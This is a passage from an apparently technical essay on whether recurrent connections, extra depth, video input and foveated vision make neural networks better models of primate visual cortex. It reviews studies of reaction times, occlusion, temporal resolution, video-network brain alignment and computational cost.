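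The later study, *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison with photographs and accounted for the number of arithmetic operations. The baseline was a seven-layer feedforward network. The recurrent version added lateral connections within each layer and ran for eight steps. Three enlarged feedforward networks had at least as many weights as the recurrent one. The table leaves out the one with larger grids, which was less accurate than the baseline. The multiplication counts are calculated from the layer sizes listed in the paper.

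| Network | Weights | Multiplications per picture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline feedforward | 11.0 million | 2.0 billion | 58.4% |
| Feedforward with more maps | 40.0 million | 7.5 billion | 60.3% |
| Feedforward with twice the layers | 28.9 million | 11.9 billion | 62.7% |
| Recurrent, eight steps | 28.9 million | 85 billion | 64.4% |

The recurrent network was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the deeper feedforward network with the same number of weights, but it did about seven times as much arithmetic. All four networks look inefficient compared with EfficientNet-B2, which is 80.1% accurate and needs about 1 billion FLOPs. In these networks, the general design matters far more than whether there are loops.

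Spoerer and colleagues then let the recurrent network stop early on easy pictures. After each step the network gives a probability $p_i$ for every category, averaged over the steps so far. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two categories at 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. At 99% and 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. The network stops as soon as the entropy falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold makes its answers faster but less accurate, so the same network can trade speed for accuracy without retraining.

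When Spoerer and colleagues set the threshold so that the recurrent network used as much arithmetic on average as one of the feedforward networks, the two were about equally accurate. The largest difference was 0.7 percentage points, in favour of the feedforward network. The others were below 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

The recurrent network matched the feedforward network's accuracy for a similar amount of arithmetic only when it could stop early. When it ran for the same fixed number of steps on every picture, it was somewhat less accurate. Using the same weights at every step seems to reduce accuracy slightly, and the network makes up for this by running fewer steps on easy pictures and more on hard ones.

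The fairest test of loops themselves is to compare a recurrent network with an unrolled one. Spoerer and colleagues built an unrolled network with the same layout and arithmetic as the eight-step recurrent network, but with separate weights for every copy of a layer. It had 212.7 million weights, more than seven times as many as the recurrent network, and was more accurate.

### More time for harder pictures

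People take longer over some pictures than others, and so can a recurrent network that stops once the entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 people to press a key to say whether each of 96 photographed objects was animate, and compared their reaction times with the number of steps the network took. To let response times vary in feedforward networks too, the researchers attached eight outputs at different depths and used the position of the first output to fall below the entropy threshold as the response time.

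The recurrent network trained on ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to be closer to everyday human experience than ImageNet, predicted people's reaction times better than every feedforward network did. The version trained on ImageNet also did better than most of the feedforward networks, including the unrolled one, but not significantly better than Xception or a deep feedforward network trained on ecoset. The training pictures evidently matter as well as the loops. No network predicted an individual's times as well as the average of the other participants did.

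The unrolled network could in principle have predicted reaction times just as well, since copying the recurrent network's weights into each of its layers would make the two almost identical, but training led it to a different solution. The result is evidence that reusing weights makes a network's timing more like a person's, but it doesn't show that a feedforward network can't have such timing.

*Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks that seem to call for a step-by-step method. In one, the viewer sees two dots on a drawing of outlined shapes and has to say whether they lie on the same object. People take longer when the dots are farther apart, and longer still when the route between them is narrow or curved. They seem to solve the task by gradually spreading their attention through the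 object from a starting point.

The recurrent network in this study ran for 40 steps on most tasks. Its output was an amount of evidence for each answer, and its uncertainty $\epsilon$ was high when it had little evidence for any of them. Goetschalckx and colleagues used the total uncertainty over the run as a stand-in for reaction time:

$$\xi = \int_0^T \epsilon(t)\,dt$$

If the network ends up equally certain of its answers for two pictures, the one that left it uncertain for 30 steps scores higher than the one that left it uncertain for five.

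The network learned from correct answers alone, with no data on human reaction times. It was right on 98% of the dot pictures. Its activity began at the dots and spread until it filled the object, although it was not trained to do this. Its score was higher when the dots were farther apart or the route between them was narrow or curved, as human reaction times are.

The match with people on individual pictures was weaker, as the table shows.

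| Task | Accuracy on validation pictures | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | Correlation of 0.31 with reaction times when the answer is yes |
| Which basket will a falling ball land in? | 84% | Correlation of 0.31 with reaction times |
| Does a path join two points in a maze? | 99% | Slower for longer paths, as people are, but unaffected by the number of junctions |
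| Is a scene natural or man-made? | 83% | Correlation of 0.19 with reaction times |

A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 10% of the variation in reaction times, and one of 0.19 for about 4%. The maze result also suggests that people and the network use different methods. Junctions slow people down, perhaps because people follow one branch at a time, whereas activity in the network could spread along all the branches at once.

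This study can't show that loops are better than depth at predicting reaction times, because that comparison included no feedforward networks. Goetschalckx and colleagues did test whether several feedforward networks could handle harder versions of the dot task after training on an easy one. The ordinary ones struggled, as did a recurrent network trained by a more standard method. A Vision Transformer passed. This classifier cuts the picture into patches and compares every patch with every other, through a fixed number of layers and without loops. The researchers left it out of the later analysis because it has no obvious counterpart in biology and no activity that unfolds over time. Its success is still one of the paper's more important results for judging what a network without loops can do.

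A network without loops can also use more computation on harder pictures. Goetschalckx and colleagues describe an earlier deep convolutional network, by Figurnov and colleagues, that varied how many layers it used and which area of the picture it applied them to. They also describe recurrent networks by Bansal and colleagues that ran for longer to solve problems harder than any in their training. A feedforward network can stop before its last layer but can't continue past it, so a picture that needs more steps than the network has layers requires either a loop or a deeper network built in advance.

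### Loops as a way to save neurons

If the brain uses loops to save space, the recurrent networks that most resemble it should be those that achieve high accuracy with few units. Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2022) report this pattern in *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off*. They conclude that loops serve to "fit a high-performing network in cortex", using time in place of space.

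An earlier version of the work, *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021), describes in more detail how the researchers found such networks. They started with a six-layer feedforward network based on AlexNet and added standard recurrent circuits from other areas of machine learning. These circuits helped only a little. Making the feedforward network wider or deeper helped more and added fewer weights.

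The researchers then designed circuits that added gating, in which a unit's current state controls how much new input it lets through, and a bypass, which lets the first wave of input pass to the next layer unaltered. They also ran an automated search through thousands of arrangements of local loops and long-range feedback. A typical network from the end of the search had about 75% as many weights as ResNet-34, a feedforward network with almost twice as many layers, and was nearly as accurate on ImageNet.

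Whether loops improve a network therefore depends heavily on the details of the circuit. A network from the early, random phase of the search did little better than the six-layer original. Another control had no loops, but its units' activity faded gradually after their input stopped. It did no better than the original, so a response that changes over time is not enough to improve recognition.

Nayebi and colleagues also compared their networks with recordings from V4 and IT. They fitted one set of weights to the whole 260 ms response, reasoning that a model neuron should correspond to the same real neuron throughout. The recurrent networks predicted the early response about as well as the original feedforward network did, and the late response better.

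The late advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because any network that retains its activity is favored late in the response, whatever its loops compute. The pictures stayed on the screen for 100 ms, and a feedforward network's output ends a fixed delay after its input does, while the neurons keep firing. Kar and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting new weights to each time slice, and in their recordings deeper feedforward networks predicted some of the late response.

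The networks' timing is better evidence for the idea that loops save space. Recurrent networks predicted which pictures have late object solution times better than even the deepest feedforward networks. The best predictors were accurate networks with few units, though the pattern was less consistent when size was measured by the number of weights. These results fit a brain that is short of room for neurons, but they would also be expected if loops and extra layers do much the same job and cortex happens to use loops.

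### Size, depth and difficult pictures

If loops help at all, they should help most with difficult pictures. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* compares 15 networks with 218 people on pictures from eight categories, such as cats, buses and bananas. The researchers made the pictures harder in 16 ways, by adding clutter, covering or deleting parts of the object, or scrambling some of the visual detail. Nine of the networks had loops, and the other six were feedforward. Two of the feedforward networks were made by adding layers to smaller networks, to give them roughly as many weights as particular networks with loops.

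Larger networks were more accurate, with a correlation between accuracy and number of weights of 0.69 overall and 0.75 for the harder manipulations. After the researchers controlled for size, loops made no significant difference. The most accurate network was VGG16, a feedforward classifier with 110 million weights. It also came closest to people in which manipulations were hardest for it.

The comparison, if anything, favored recurrent networks, because each ran for five steps and so did more arithmetic with its weights than a feedforward network does in one pass. However, 15 networks are too few to rule out a small benefit from loops. The estimated effect of architecture was 1.3 percentage points, close to the advantage that Spoerer and colleagues found with equal numbers of weights, so the two studies are compatible. The researchers also point out that recurrent networks would compare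 better if size were measured by the number of units, because they can do more computation without adding units.

The networks' mistakes are harder to reconcile with the idea that loops make a network more human. The researchers counted how often people and networks mistook each category for each of the others, and correlated the two sets of counts. Larger recurrent networks matched people's mistakes less well, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and match quality. The feedforward networks showed no such decline, and VGG16 matched people about as well as the noise in the human data allowed.

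That noise was considerable, since two halves of the human data correlated at only 0.52. The trend also rests on nine networks from two families, so it may reflect how those families implement loops. Still, it usefully qualifies the studies of reaction time and brain activity, because a recurrent network can resemble people in its response times but make different errors.

Researchers connect loops with partly hidden objects more often than with any other hard case. Kang and colleagues trained 23 kinds of network to name both items in pictures of two overlapping pieces of clothing, with 50% to 75% of the rear item covered. The study controls for network size in several ways, and whether loops help depends on which control is used.

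One recurrent network with half the usual number of units had about as many weights as the basic feedforward network and outperformed it. Another had all the usual recurrent connections but ran for only one step, so it could not use them. It did worse than the feedforward networks, which suggests that the extra weights alone did not help. But a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers, each four times as wide as in the basic network, beat most of the recurrent networks and nearly equalled the best, which ran for ten steps.

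Computational depth, the largest number of successive operations between the picture and the answer, predicted accuracy best. Each layer adds one to the depth of a feedforward network, and each extra step adds one to the depth of a recurrent network. Accuracy rose with depth and levelled off above about eight, while the total number of weights predicted it only weakly. Accuracy fell slightly when Kang and colleagues forced some layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights, as a loop does, so repeating the same operation had no advantage of its own.

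The recurrent and feedforward networks differed in one aspect of their method, called explaining away. A viewer who has recognised a bag in front of a shirt can attribute the shirt's odd shape to the bag, instead of looking for an unfamiliar object with that shape. Most of the recurrent networks named the rear item more accurately if they had to name the front item one step earlier. Feedforward networks, which named both items at once, did slightly worse on the rear item when they also had to name the front one.

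Kang and colleagues tested whether the recurrent networks were using information about the front item. Between the two steps, they replaced a network's internal activity with activity from an identical network that had seen the same rear item behind a different front item. Recognition of the rear item got significantly worse. In the reverse experiment, changing the rear item had little effect on recognition of the front item, which was fully visible.

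Explaining away can be done without a loop. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that named the front item at an intermediate layer and the rear item at a later one. These did better on the rear item than networks of the same depth that named the two in the opposite order. Recognising the front item first helped. A loop is a more natural way to arrange this, but the later layers of a feedforward network can use the information about the front item as well as the later time steps of a network with a loop.

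People seem to explain away too. In an online experiment, participants saw a single object, then a picture of one object partly hiding another, and had to name the hidden one. When the first object was the one that later hid the other, they were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% when it was a random object, and they answered about 40 ms sooner. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the checks on attention and response time, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result shows that knowing what is in front helps people recognise what is behind, but not whether the brain uses loops to do it.

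All the feedforward networks in these comparisons are small by 2026 standards, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of networks without loops. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did very well on objects in unusual poses, is better evidence. Models of this kind process a picture through a fixed stack of layers. Their only loop is feeding each word of their answer back in before producing the next.

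## Tests with moving images

Most of the experiments and networks described so far used still pictures. Extra layers can substitute for missing recurrent connections, but they can't recover information that isn't in the input. A single frame doesn't show how fast an object is moving or, often, in which direction. How much a frame-by-frame classifier misses depends on how finely the visual system samples time and how much of visual cortex uses that information.

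### How finely vision samples time

How fast people can see depends on the judgement they are making, whereas a film camera's rate of 24 pictures a second limits everything in the film. *Seeing slow and seeing fast* (Holcombe, 2009) compares experiments in which a display alternates between two states, faster and faster, until people can no longer make a particular judgement about it. The limits range from about three cycles per second to at least 50.

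Alternation is a stricter test of how finely vision divides time than a brief flash. A mechanism that averages its input over 100 ms can still detect a 5 ms flash if the flash is bright enough, so the shortest visible flash is a poor measure of temporal resolution. However, a mechanism that averages over a whole cycle of alternation blurs the two states together and retains no information about either.

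| Judgement | Highest rate at which people succeed (cycles per second) | Half a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a light flickers | 50 or more | 10 ms or less |
| Which way a striped pattern moves | 30 | 17 ms |
| Depth, from the difference between the two eyes' views | 30 | 17 ms |
| Where two fields of flickering dots meet | 30 | 17 ms |
| Which colour goes with which tilt, at the same place | 20 | 25 ms |
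| Relative timing of two separate flickering lights | 7 to 10 | 50 to 70 ms |
| Which colour goes with which shape, at separate places | 3 | 170 ms |

In one of the slow cases, dots move left and right behind a window and switch between black and white each time they reverse direction. At about five alternations per second, many people still see both colours and both directions but can't say which colour goes with which direction.

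The figure for separate lights comes from *Parsing Pulses* (Lisech, 2025). Lisech asked people to judge the relative timing of two flickering lights and varied the distance between them. People could do this at faster flicker rates when the lights were close together, probably because nearby lights that flash in turn look like one moving light, and motion detectors are fast. When Lisech showed separate images to the two eyes, closeness no longer helped. Without the motion cue, people could not judge the timing above 7 to 10 cycles per second.

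Holcombe proposes that early visual cortex has specialised detectors for a few things, such as motion and edges, and that every other judgement requires slower, more general processing later on. These later stages use the output of the fast detectors. Holcombe concedes that the gap between fast and slow limits might partly reflect which results researchers chose to report. Some slowing happens early, though. Lisech describes monkey recordings by Hawken and colleagues in which the highest frequency that neurons could follow fell by about 20 cycles per second between the LGN and the output layers of V1.

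Carlsmith's ten images a second is close to the slow limits and far below the fast ones. A person can see which way a striped pattern is moving when 30 stripes pass each point every second. At ten frames a second, the pattern moves exactly three stripe spacings between frames, so every frame is identical and the pattern seems to stand still. At 60 frames a second, it moves half a stripe spacing between frames, which looks the same in either direction, so a program needs more than 60 frames a second to detect the direction. Only the program's fast detectors need the extra frames, so it can recognise objects less often.

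### How a cell detects direction

Many V1 cells respond to a bar moving one way and hardly at all to the same bar moving the other way. A cell can do this by combining signals from neighbouring points after different delays. In a simplified version with three points, the response is

$$r(t) = f\big(x_1(t-40) + x_2(t-20) + x_3(t)\big)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is 1 if the bar is at point $i$ at time $t$ (in milliseconds) and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is zero unless the sum exceeds 1.5. If the bar reaches points 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 20 and 40 ms, all three signals arrive together at 40 ms. The sum is 3 and the cell fires. If the bar goes the other way, it reaches point 3 at 0 ms, point 2 at 20 ms and point 1 at 40 ms. The signals then arrive at 0, 40 and 80 ms, the sum never exceeds 1, and the cell stays silent.

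This cell needs delays but no loops. A frame-by-frame classifier has neither, and its output $\mathcal{N}(X_t)$ depends only on the current frame. Averaging the outputs over a clip of $T$ frames doesn't help:

$$\bar{\mathcal{N}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{N}(X_t)$$

The sum is the same whatever order the frames are in, so a door opening and the same door closing give the same result. The classifier can sometimes predict direction from appearance, because cars mostly drive the way they face, but it can't measure the motion.

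A frame-by-frame classifier therefore can't represent direction of motion, however large it is, although visual cortex can. One fairly simple remedy is to extend each 3-by-3 grid of weights over three successive frames, which gives 27 positions instead of 9 and triples the multiplications for the same number of maps. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and pass its successive outputs to a small network with a memory.

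### Responses that depend on earlier input

Memory also matters when nothing in the scene moves. Because of adaptation, a neuron's response to a picture depends partly on how strongly it has just been firing. Giving EfficientNet-B2's units adaptation would take very little arithmetic. Let each unit keep a running average $a$ of its input $x$ and subtract part of it:

$$a(t) = \lambda\,a(t-1) + (1-\lambda)\,x(t), \qquad r(t) = x(t) - k\,a(t)$$

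If $\lambda$ and $k$ are both 0.5, $a$ starts at zero and the input stays at 1, the response falls from 0.75 at the first step to 0.625 at the second and 0.56 at the third, then levels off at 0.5. The update takes three multiplications per unit, which would add roughly 11% to the arithmetic in EfficientNet-B0's first layer. Nayebi and colleagues found that units with fading activity didn't improve recognition of stills, but memory of earlier input is of little use when the image doesn't change.

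*One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos* (Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that higher visual areas combine input over longer periods than lower ones do.

V1 also represents motion that never reached the eye. When two lights flash alternately in separate places, people see a single light moving back and forth, which is called apparent motion. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Shim describes brain scans in which V1 filled in the gap between the two flashes. Shim argues that because nothing appeared in the gap, the signal must have come from feedback or lateral connections rather than from the eye. Lisech describes a related study by Goebel and colleagues, in which V1, V3A and MT (a motion-sensitive area) responded to apparent motion, MT most strongly.

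The first time the two lights flash, the brain can't fill in the path between them until the second appears, because it doesn't yet know where that light will be. Once the pattern repeats, the brain can predict the second light's position. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) cites experiments in which the human brain represented a moving object's next position before the input arrived, and others in which part of a familiar sequence made early visual cortex represent the whole sequence.

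Filling in is good evidence that V1 does more than a forward pass over the current frame. It is weaker evidence that V1 can do something a feedforward network can't, because a feedforward network given both flashes as input could compute the path between them.

### Moving objects in IT

Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) ran the strongest test of video networks as models of the ventral stream, in *Better, But Not Sufficient*. They recorded from 131 sites in IT while two monkeys kept their eyes still and watched 300 ms natural videos of 18 frames each. They then tried to predict the responses from three kinds of network: feedforward image classifiers run on each frame, recurrent networks, and networks trained on video.

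The image classifiers predicted the early response (about 90 to 180 ms) fairly well, but the late response (about 480 to 570 ms) much less well. Video networks did modestly better in the late window. The recurrent networks did about as well as the feedforward ones.

If those times are measured from the start of the video, the late window begins 180 ms after the last frame. A network that processes one frame at a time could then predict IT's late response only from frames shown at least 180 ms earlier. Some of the video networks' advantage may therefore come from combining frames over a longer span, rather than from a closer match to how IT processes motion.

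In a second test, Dunnhofer and colleagues trained a decoder to tell from IT activity which way an object was moving in the natural videos. They then tested it on versions in which random pixels replaced the objects and the background but moved exactly as the originals had. Any single frame of such a video is noise, so only the motion reveals an object. The decoder could still tell the direction from IT activity. Decoders trained on video networks did better on the natural videos than those trained on image classifiers, but fell to chance on the noise videos.

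IT evidently represents direction of motion independently of what the object looks like. This is surprising because most models treat IT as the end of a recognition pathway. It also matters for the classifier, which is supposed to match this part of the brain.

The networks' failure is harder to interpret because their decoders were trained only on natural videos. The networks may have represented the motion of the noise in a different form, which a decoder trained on the noise could have read. They clearly lacked a single code for motion that served both kinds of video, but other results suggest that training can produce something closer to one. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* identifies recognizing objects and recognizing motion without appearance as the two computations that best explain the visual hierarchy, and reports that both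 emerge in networks trained to model how the world changes over time.

### Image and video networks compared with human brains

Most large comparisons in people use the BOLD Moments Dataset. Its ten participants watched 1,102 three-second clips while fMRI tracked changes in blood oxygen throughout the brain. These changes are slow, so the recordings in effect give one pattern of activity per clip.

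Sartzetaki and colleagues compared 99 networks with these recordings. They used the 102 clips that each person had watched ten times. For every pair of clips they calculated how different the two responses were,

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the pattern of activity for clip $i$. They did this for each brain area and for each layer of each network, then measured how well the two sets of 5,151 differences agreed. A network scores well if the pairs of clips that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network.

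Unlike image classifiers, video networks usually combine frames over time and learn to name actions instead of objects. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers included ten networks that had learned to name actions but processed every frame separately. In early visual cortex, the video networks did significantly better than both kinds of image network, so the benefit came from combining frames. In most later areas, the image networks trained on actions did nearly as well as the video networks, and both did better than the object classifiers, so the benefit there came from learning about actions.

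The advantage of combining frames wasn't especially large in MT, which is surprising because MT is the area best known for processing motion. Sartzetaki and colleagues note that an earlier study by Garcia and colleagues did find a benefit there, and suggest that differences in method may explain the disagreement.

Electrical recordings can track how the brain's response changes during a clip. *The Human Brain as a Dynamic Mixture of Expert Models*, by Sartzetaki, Zonneveld and colleagues, compared more than 100 networks with scalp recordings of people watching short videos. Activity at the back of the head first resembled the successive layers of networks that recognise objects in stills. It then resembled the middle layers of networks that combine frames to recognise actions, and its timing followed the video. Activity at the front of the head best matched networks that recognise actions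 from single frames, and its timing did not follow the video. An image classifier may therefore model the first response to a clip reasonably well but the later response poorly.

The video networks in the first study had learned from labelled actions. The newer V-JEPA family learns without labels, by predicting summaries of a video's hidden parts instead of their pixels. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) tested 47 networks on the BOLD Moments recordings, and V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall score. But in many brain areas, several other networks did about equally well by the study's criterion. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned still images and saw the videos one frame at a time, was among the best of these.

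This near-tie is weak evidence that motion doesn't matter. The researchers averaged each network's activity over the three seconds, and fMRI similarly blends the brain's activity over time. Playing a clip backwards would therefore leave the image networks' scores unchanged, and a network that represents the order of events would score little better for it.

Höfling and colleagues also doubt that a high score means much. On one of their two measures, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every area. They therefore added a stricter test, based on how well activity in one person's V1 predicts activity in each area of another person's brain. It predicts V1 well and other areas to varying degrees, and this profile is much the same from person to person. A network layer that matches V1 should have the same profile. All the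 networks fell short of the match between two brains, and V-JEPA 2 did particularly badly, failing in most areas. On one measure, its layer for V1 matched V1 and higher areas about equally well, whereas a person's V1 predicts another person's V1 better than it predicts higher areas. V-JEPA 2 may predict brain activity very well without working much like visual cortex.

Bang and colleagues looked for evidence of prediction by having Helios, a network that generates video, continue each three-second clip for another second. The activity involved in generating that second accounted for about 0.334 of the explainable variation in visual cortex, compared with 0.301 for a related network that reconstructed the original clip from a noisy copy. The two networks performed about equally well in V1, and Helios's advantage was mostly in higher areas.

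The result fits the idea that higher areas anticipate what comes next, but a simpler explanation is that the network's activity summarizes the last three seconds well. The best match came at the first of 50 steps, when the future frames were still almost pure noise, so nearly everything the activity contained about the video at that point must have come from the clip that the viewers had also seen. A good summary of that clip might match the brain equally well, whether or not the brain uses it for prediction.

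### Motion, training data or size

A network trained on video usually differs from an image classifier in size and training data as well as in its use of motion. The study that best separates these differences is *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, in which Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network directly on recordings from mouse brains to predict how neurons respond to video. Its shared core was trained on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. The core contains grids of weights that extend over time, followed by recurrent units with a memory. Other parts take account of where the mouse's eyes point, how wide its pupils are and whether it is running.

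The researchers scored the network by the correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise. When trained on the same recordings as the best earlier model, the network scored 25% to 46% higher. More data can't explain this, so the improvement must come from the design and the training method. The researchers changed one part at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Change to the network | Loss of accuracy |
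|---|---|
| Train with a less suitable measure of error | 9.6% |
| Leave out running and pupil size | 2.8% |
| Leave out eye position | 2.3% |
| Use grids that cover one frame instead of several | 0.88% |

The version in the last row had no grids over time, but it kept its recurrent units, which could still compare one frame with the next. The result therefore shows only that the network didn't need both ways of comparing frames, not that motion hardly matters.

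Wang and colleagues attribute the network's accuracy mainly to the larger data set. They froze the shared core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice. With less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, the typical neuron's score passed 0.65, whereas networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes to reach that score. In another set of mouse recordings, the shared core raised the range of scores from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Although the core was trained only on natural videos, it also helped to predict responses to still images, moving dots and drifting patterns.

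Work on stills also points to data over size. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people looking at still images. They fitted curves of the form

$$S = E - A\,(X + 10^{\lambda})^{-\alpha}$$

where $S$ is how well a network predicts brain activity, $X$ is the number of training images, the number of weights or the total training computation, and the other letters are constants. As $X$ grows, the score rises towards a ceiling $E$. More training images helped more than more weights did, and both eventually stopped helping. CORnet, the network with loops that Kar and colleagues tested, did well with very little training, but networks without loops could overtake it when they had more.

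The quantity of video seems to matter less than its content. Sartzetaki and colleagues found almost no difference between networks trained on a collection of 400 kinds of action and the same networks trained on an extended version with 710. But networks trained on a collection that never shows faces matched the brain's face areas less well. Model size also made little difference in Höfling and colleagues' results, where the "large" and "giant" versions of V-JEPA 2 had similar scores across areas.

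Combining frames thus seems to give a real gain in early visual cortex and in the late response of IT. Elsewhere, much of the apparent benefit of video could come from what the networks were trained to recognise and how much training data they had.

### What a second of video costs

Video networks look expensive beside EfficientNet-B2, but most of the difference comes from their size. V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are video versions of the Vision Transformer, with patches that cover 16 by 16 pixels over two frames. They turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. For $N$ tokens, each a list of $d$ numbers, a standard layer takes roughly

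$$N\,(12d^2 + 2Nd)$$

multiplications. The first term is for processing each token separately and the second for comparing it with the others. Handling frames together halves the number of tokens, since each covers two frames, but it gives every token far more others to be compared with.

*PriVi* (2025) gives the dimensions of V-JEPA, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives the dimensions of a large V-JEPA 2. The table shows the formula's results for both models and, for comparison, for the same layers run on each frame separately.

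| Network and input | Tokens, frames together | Multiplications per layer, frames together | Multiplications per layer, frames separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels | 1,568 | 25 billion | 41 billion |
| V-JEPA 2, 64 frames of 256 by 256 pixels | 8,192 | 384 billion | 402 billion |

Processing the frames together takes about 40% less computation than processing them one by one for the 16-frame clip, and about 4% less for the 64-frame clip. By the same formula, it takes more for clips longer than about 70 frames.

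The networks are much larger than EfficientNet-B2. V-JEPA 2 has 40 such layers, so processing 64 frames takes about 15 trillion multiplications, or 240 billion per frame. At ten frames a second, it needs about 2.4 trillion multiplications a second, compared with 10 billion for EfficientNet-B2.

Among the action networks that Sartzetaki and colleagues tested, which needed up to about 400 billion FLOPs per run, those that used more computation tended to match later brain areas less well. The correlations between computation and match were −0.49 and −0.48 in the two areas where the link was strongest. The networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that extra computation worsens the match, but it gives no support to the idea that matching the brain's response to video takes hundreds of times as much arithmetic.

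Engineers can also save arithmetic by giving fast and slow judgements different inputs. EfficientNet needs about a sixteenth as much arithmetic for a frame at a quarter of the width and height, so 60 such frames need less than four full-size ones. A system could therefore follow coarse motion at 60 frames a second and recognise objects in full-size frames at 10 a second, using less than 40% more arithmetic than recognition alone. The eye's signals divide in a partly similar way. Lisech describes one set of LGN cells that responds best to rapid changes over larger regions, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, and another that carries colour and fine detail and responds best at 10 to 15.

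Successive frames are often nearly identical, which allows a further saving. The weighted sums in a network's layer have a useful property:

$$W * X_t = W * X_{t-1} + W * (X_t - X_{t-1})$$

If a program has stored the sums for the previous frame, it only has to process the difference between the frames, which is zero wherever nothing changed. The next operation, such as replacing negative values with zero, can't be computed from the difference alone, but the program only has to redo it where the sums changed.

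The saving shrinks with depth because changes spread. Suppose an object moves within a region of 32 by 32 pixels in a frame of 224 by 224, about 2% of the area. Each layer with a 3-by-3 grid widens the affected region by one pixel on every side, so after ten layers at the same resolution it measures 52 by 52 pixels, or about 5%. In a transformer, every token affects every other through attention, so an exact update may have to redo nearly everything after the first layer. Ignoring small changes can save more computation, but the answers become approximate and errors can build up over time.

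A still video gives the largest saving. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* describes feeding V-JEPA 2 a single image repeated 64 times. Processing only two of the frames cut the computation 32-fold, with no reported loss for still images. The saving for ordinary video falls somewhere between this and zero. When the camera turns or the eye jumps to a new point, almost every pixel changes at once and the program has to start again.

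## Sharp central vision and eye movements

The eye jumps to a new point three or four times a second because it sees sharply only at the centre of gaze. Limiting sharp vision to the centre saves a great deal of tissue, but the brain has to decide where to look and combine what it sees from one look to the next.

### How detail falls off

Eccentricity is the distance from the centre of gaze, measured in degrees. *Asymmetries around the visual field* (Kupers, Benson and colleagues, 2022) compared how three stages of the visual system thin out as eccentricity grows. Two of these are the cones, the light-sensitive cells that serve daylight and colour vision, and the midget ganglion cells, which collect signals from the cones and supply about 80% of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve. Between 1 and 20 degrees, cone density falls 10-fold and midget ganglion cell density falls 80-fold.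 At the very centre, each cone has two ganglion cells to itself, whereas further out each ganglion cell pools signals from several cones.

V1, the third stage, favours the centre even more. Its cortical magnification $M$ is the number of millimetres of V1 that serve one degree of the visual field:

$$M = \frac{M_0}{1 + E/E_2}$$

Here $E$ is the eccentricity in degrees, $M_0$ is the magnification at the centre of gaze, and $E_2$ is the eccentricity at which magnification is half of $M_0$. *Cortical distance unifies the extent of parafoveal contour interactions* gives an estimate for $M_0$ of 15 to 25 mm per degree, and 0.6 to 1 degree for a constant equivalent to $E_2$. *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* gives a higher estimate for $M_0$, about 30 mm per degree.

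With $M_0$ at 20 mm per degree and $E_2$ at 0.8 degrees, magnification is 20/(1 + 5) = 3.3 mm per degree at an eccentricity of 4 degrees, and 20/(1 + 25) = 0.77 mm per degree at 20 degrees. Area scales with the square of magnification, so a patch one degree on each side gets about 11 square millimetres of V1 at 4 degrees and 0.6 at 20. Between 1 and 20 degrees the area falls about 130-fold, which fits Kupers and colleagues' finding that V1 area per square degree falls faster with eccentricity than ganglion cell density does. The formula averages over directions, but at 3.5 degrees V1 devotes about 52% more surface to places left and right of the centre than to those above and below it.

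Visual performance follows this allocation fairly closely. In *Cortical magnification eliminates differences in contrast sensitivity*, viewers judged the tilt of faint striped patches at 2 and 6 degrees. They did worse at 6 degrees, but the difference disappeared when the researchers enlarged the outer patches to cover as much of V1 as the inner ones. By the formula, this takes an enlargement of about 2.4 times. Letter recognition follows the same trend. According to *Covert-attention shifting superseded*, people can recognise a single letter at an eccentricity of 5 degrees if it is at least about 0.2 degrees in size, but at 30 degrees it must be about 1.3 degrees.

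Neighbouring objects also make one another harder to recognise in the periphery, an effect called crowding, so peripheral vision is worse than blur alone would make it. People rarely notice any of this. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Storrs says much of the apparent richness of human vision is illusory, because people don't see crisply or in colour towards the edge of their vision. This overstates the loss of colour, since people can see the colour of large enough objects out to 40 degrees or more.

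### The cost of seeing sharply everywhere

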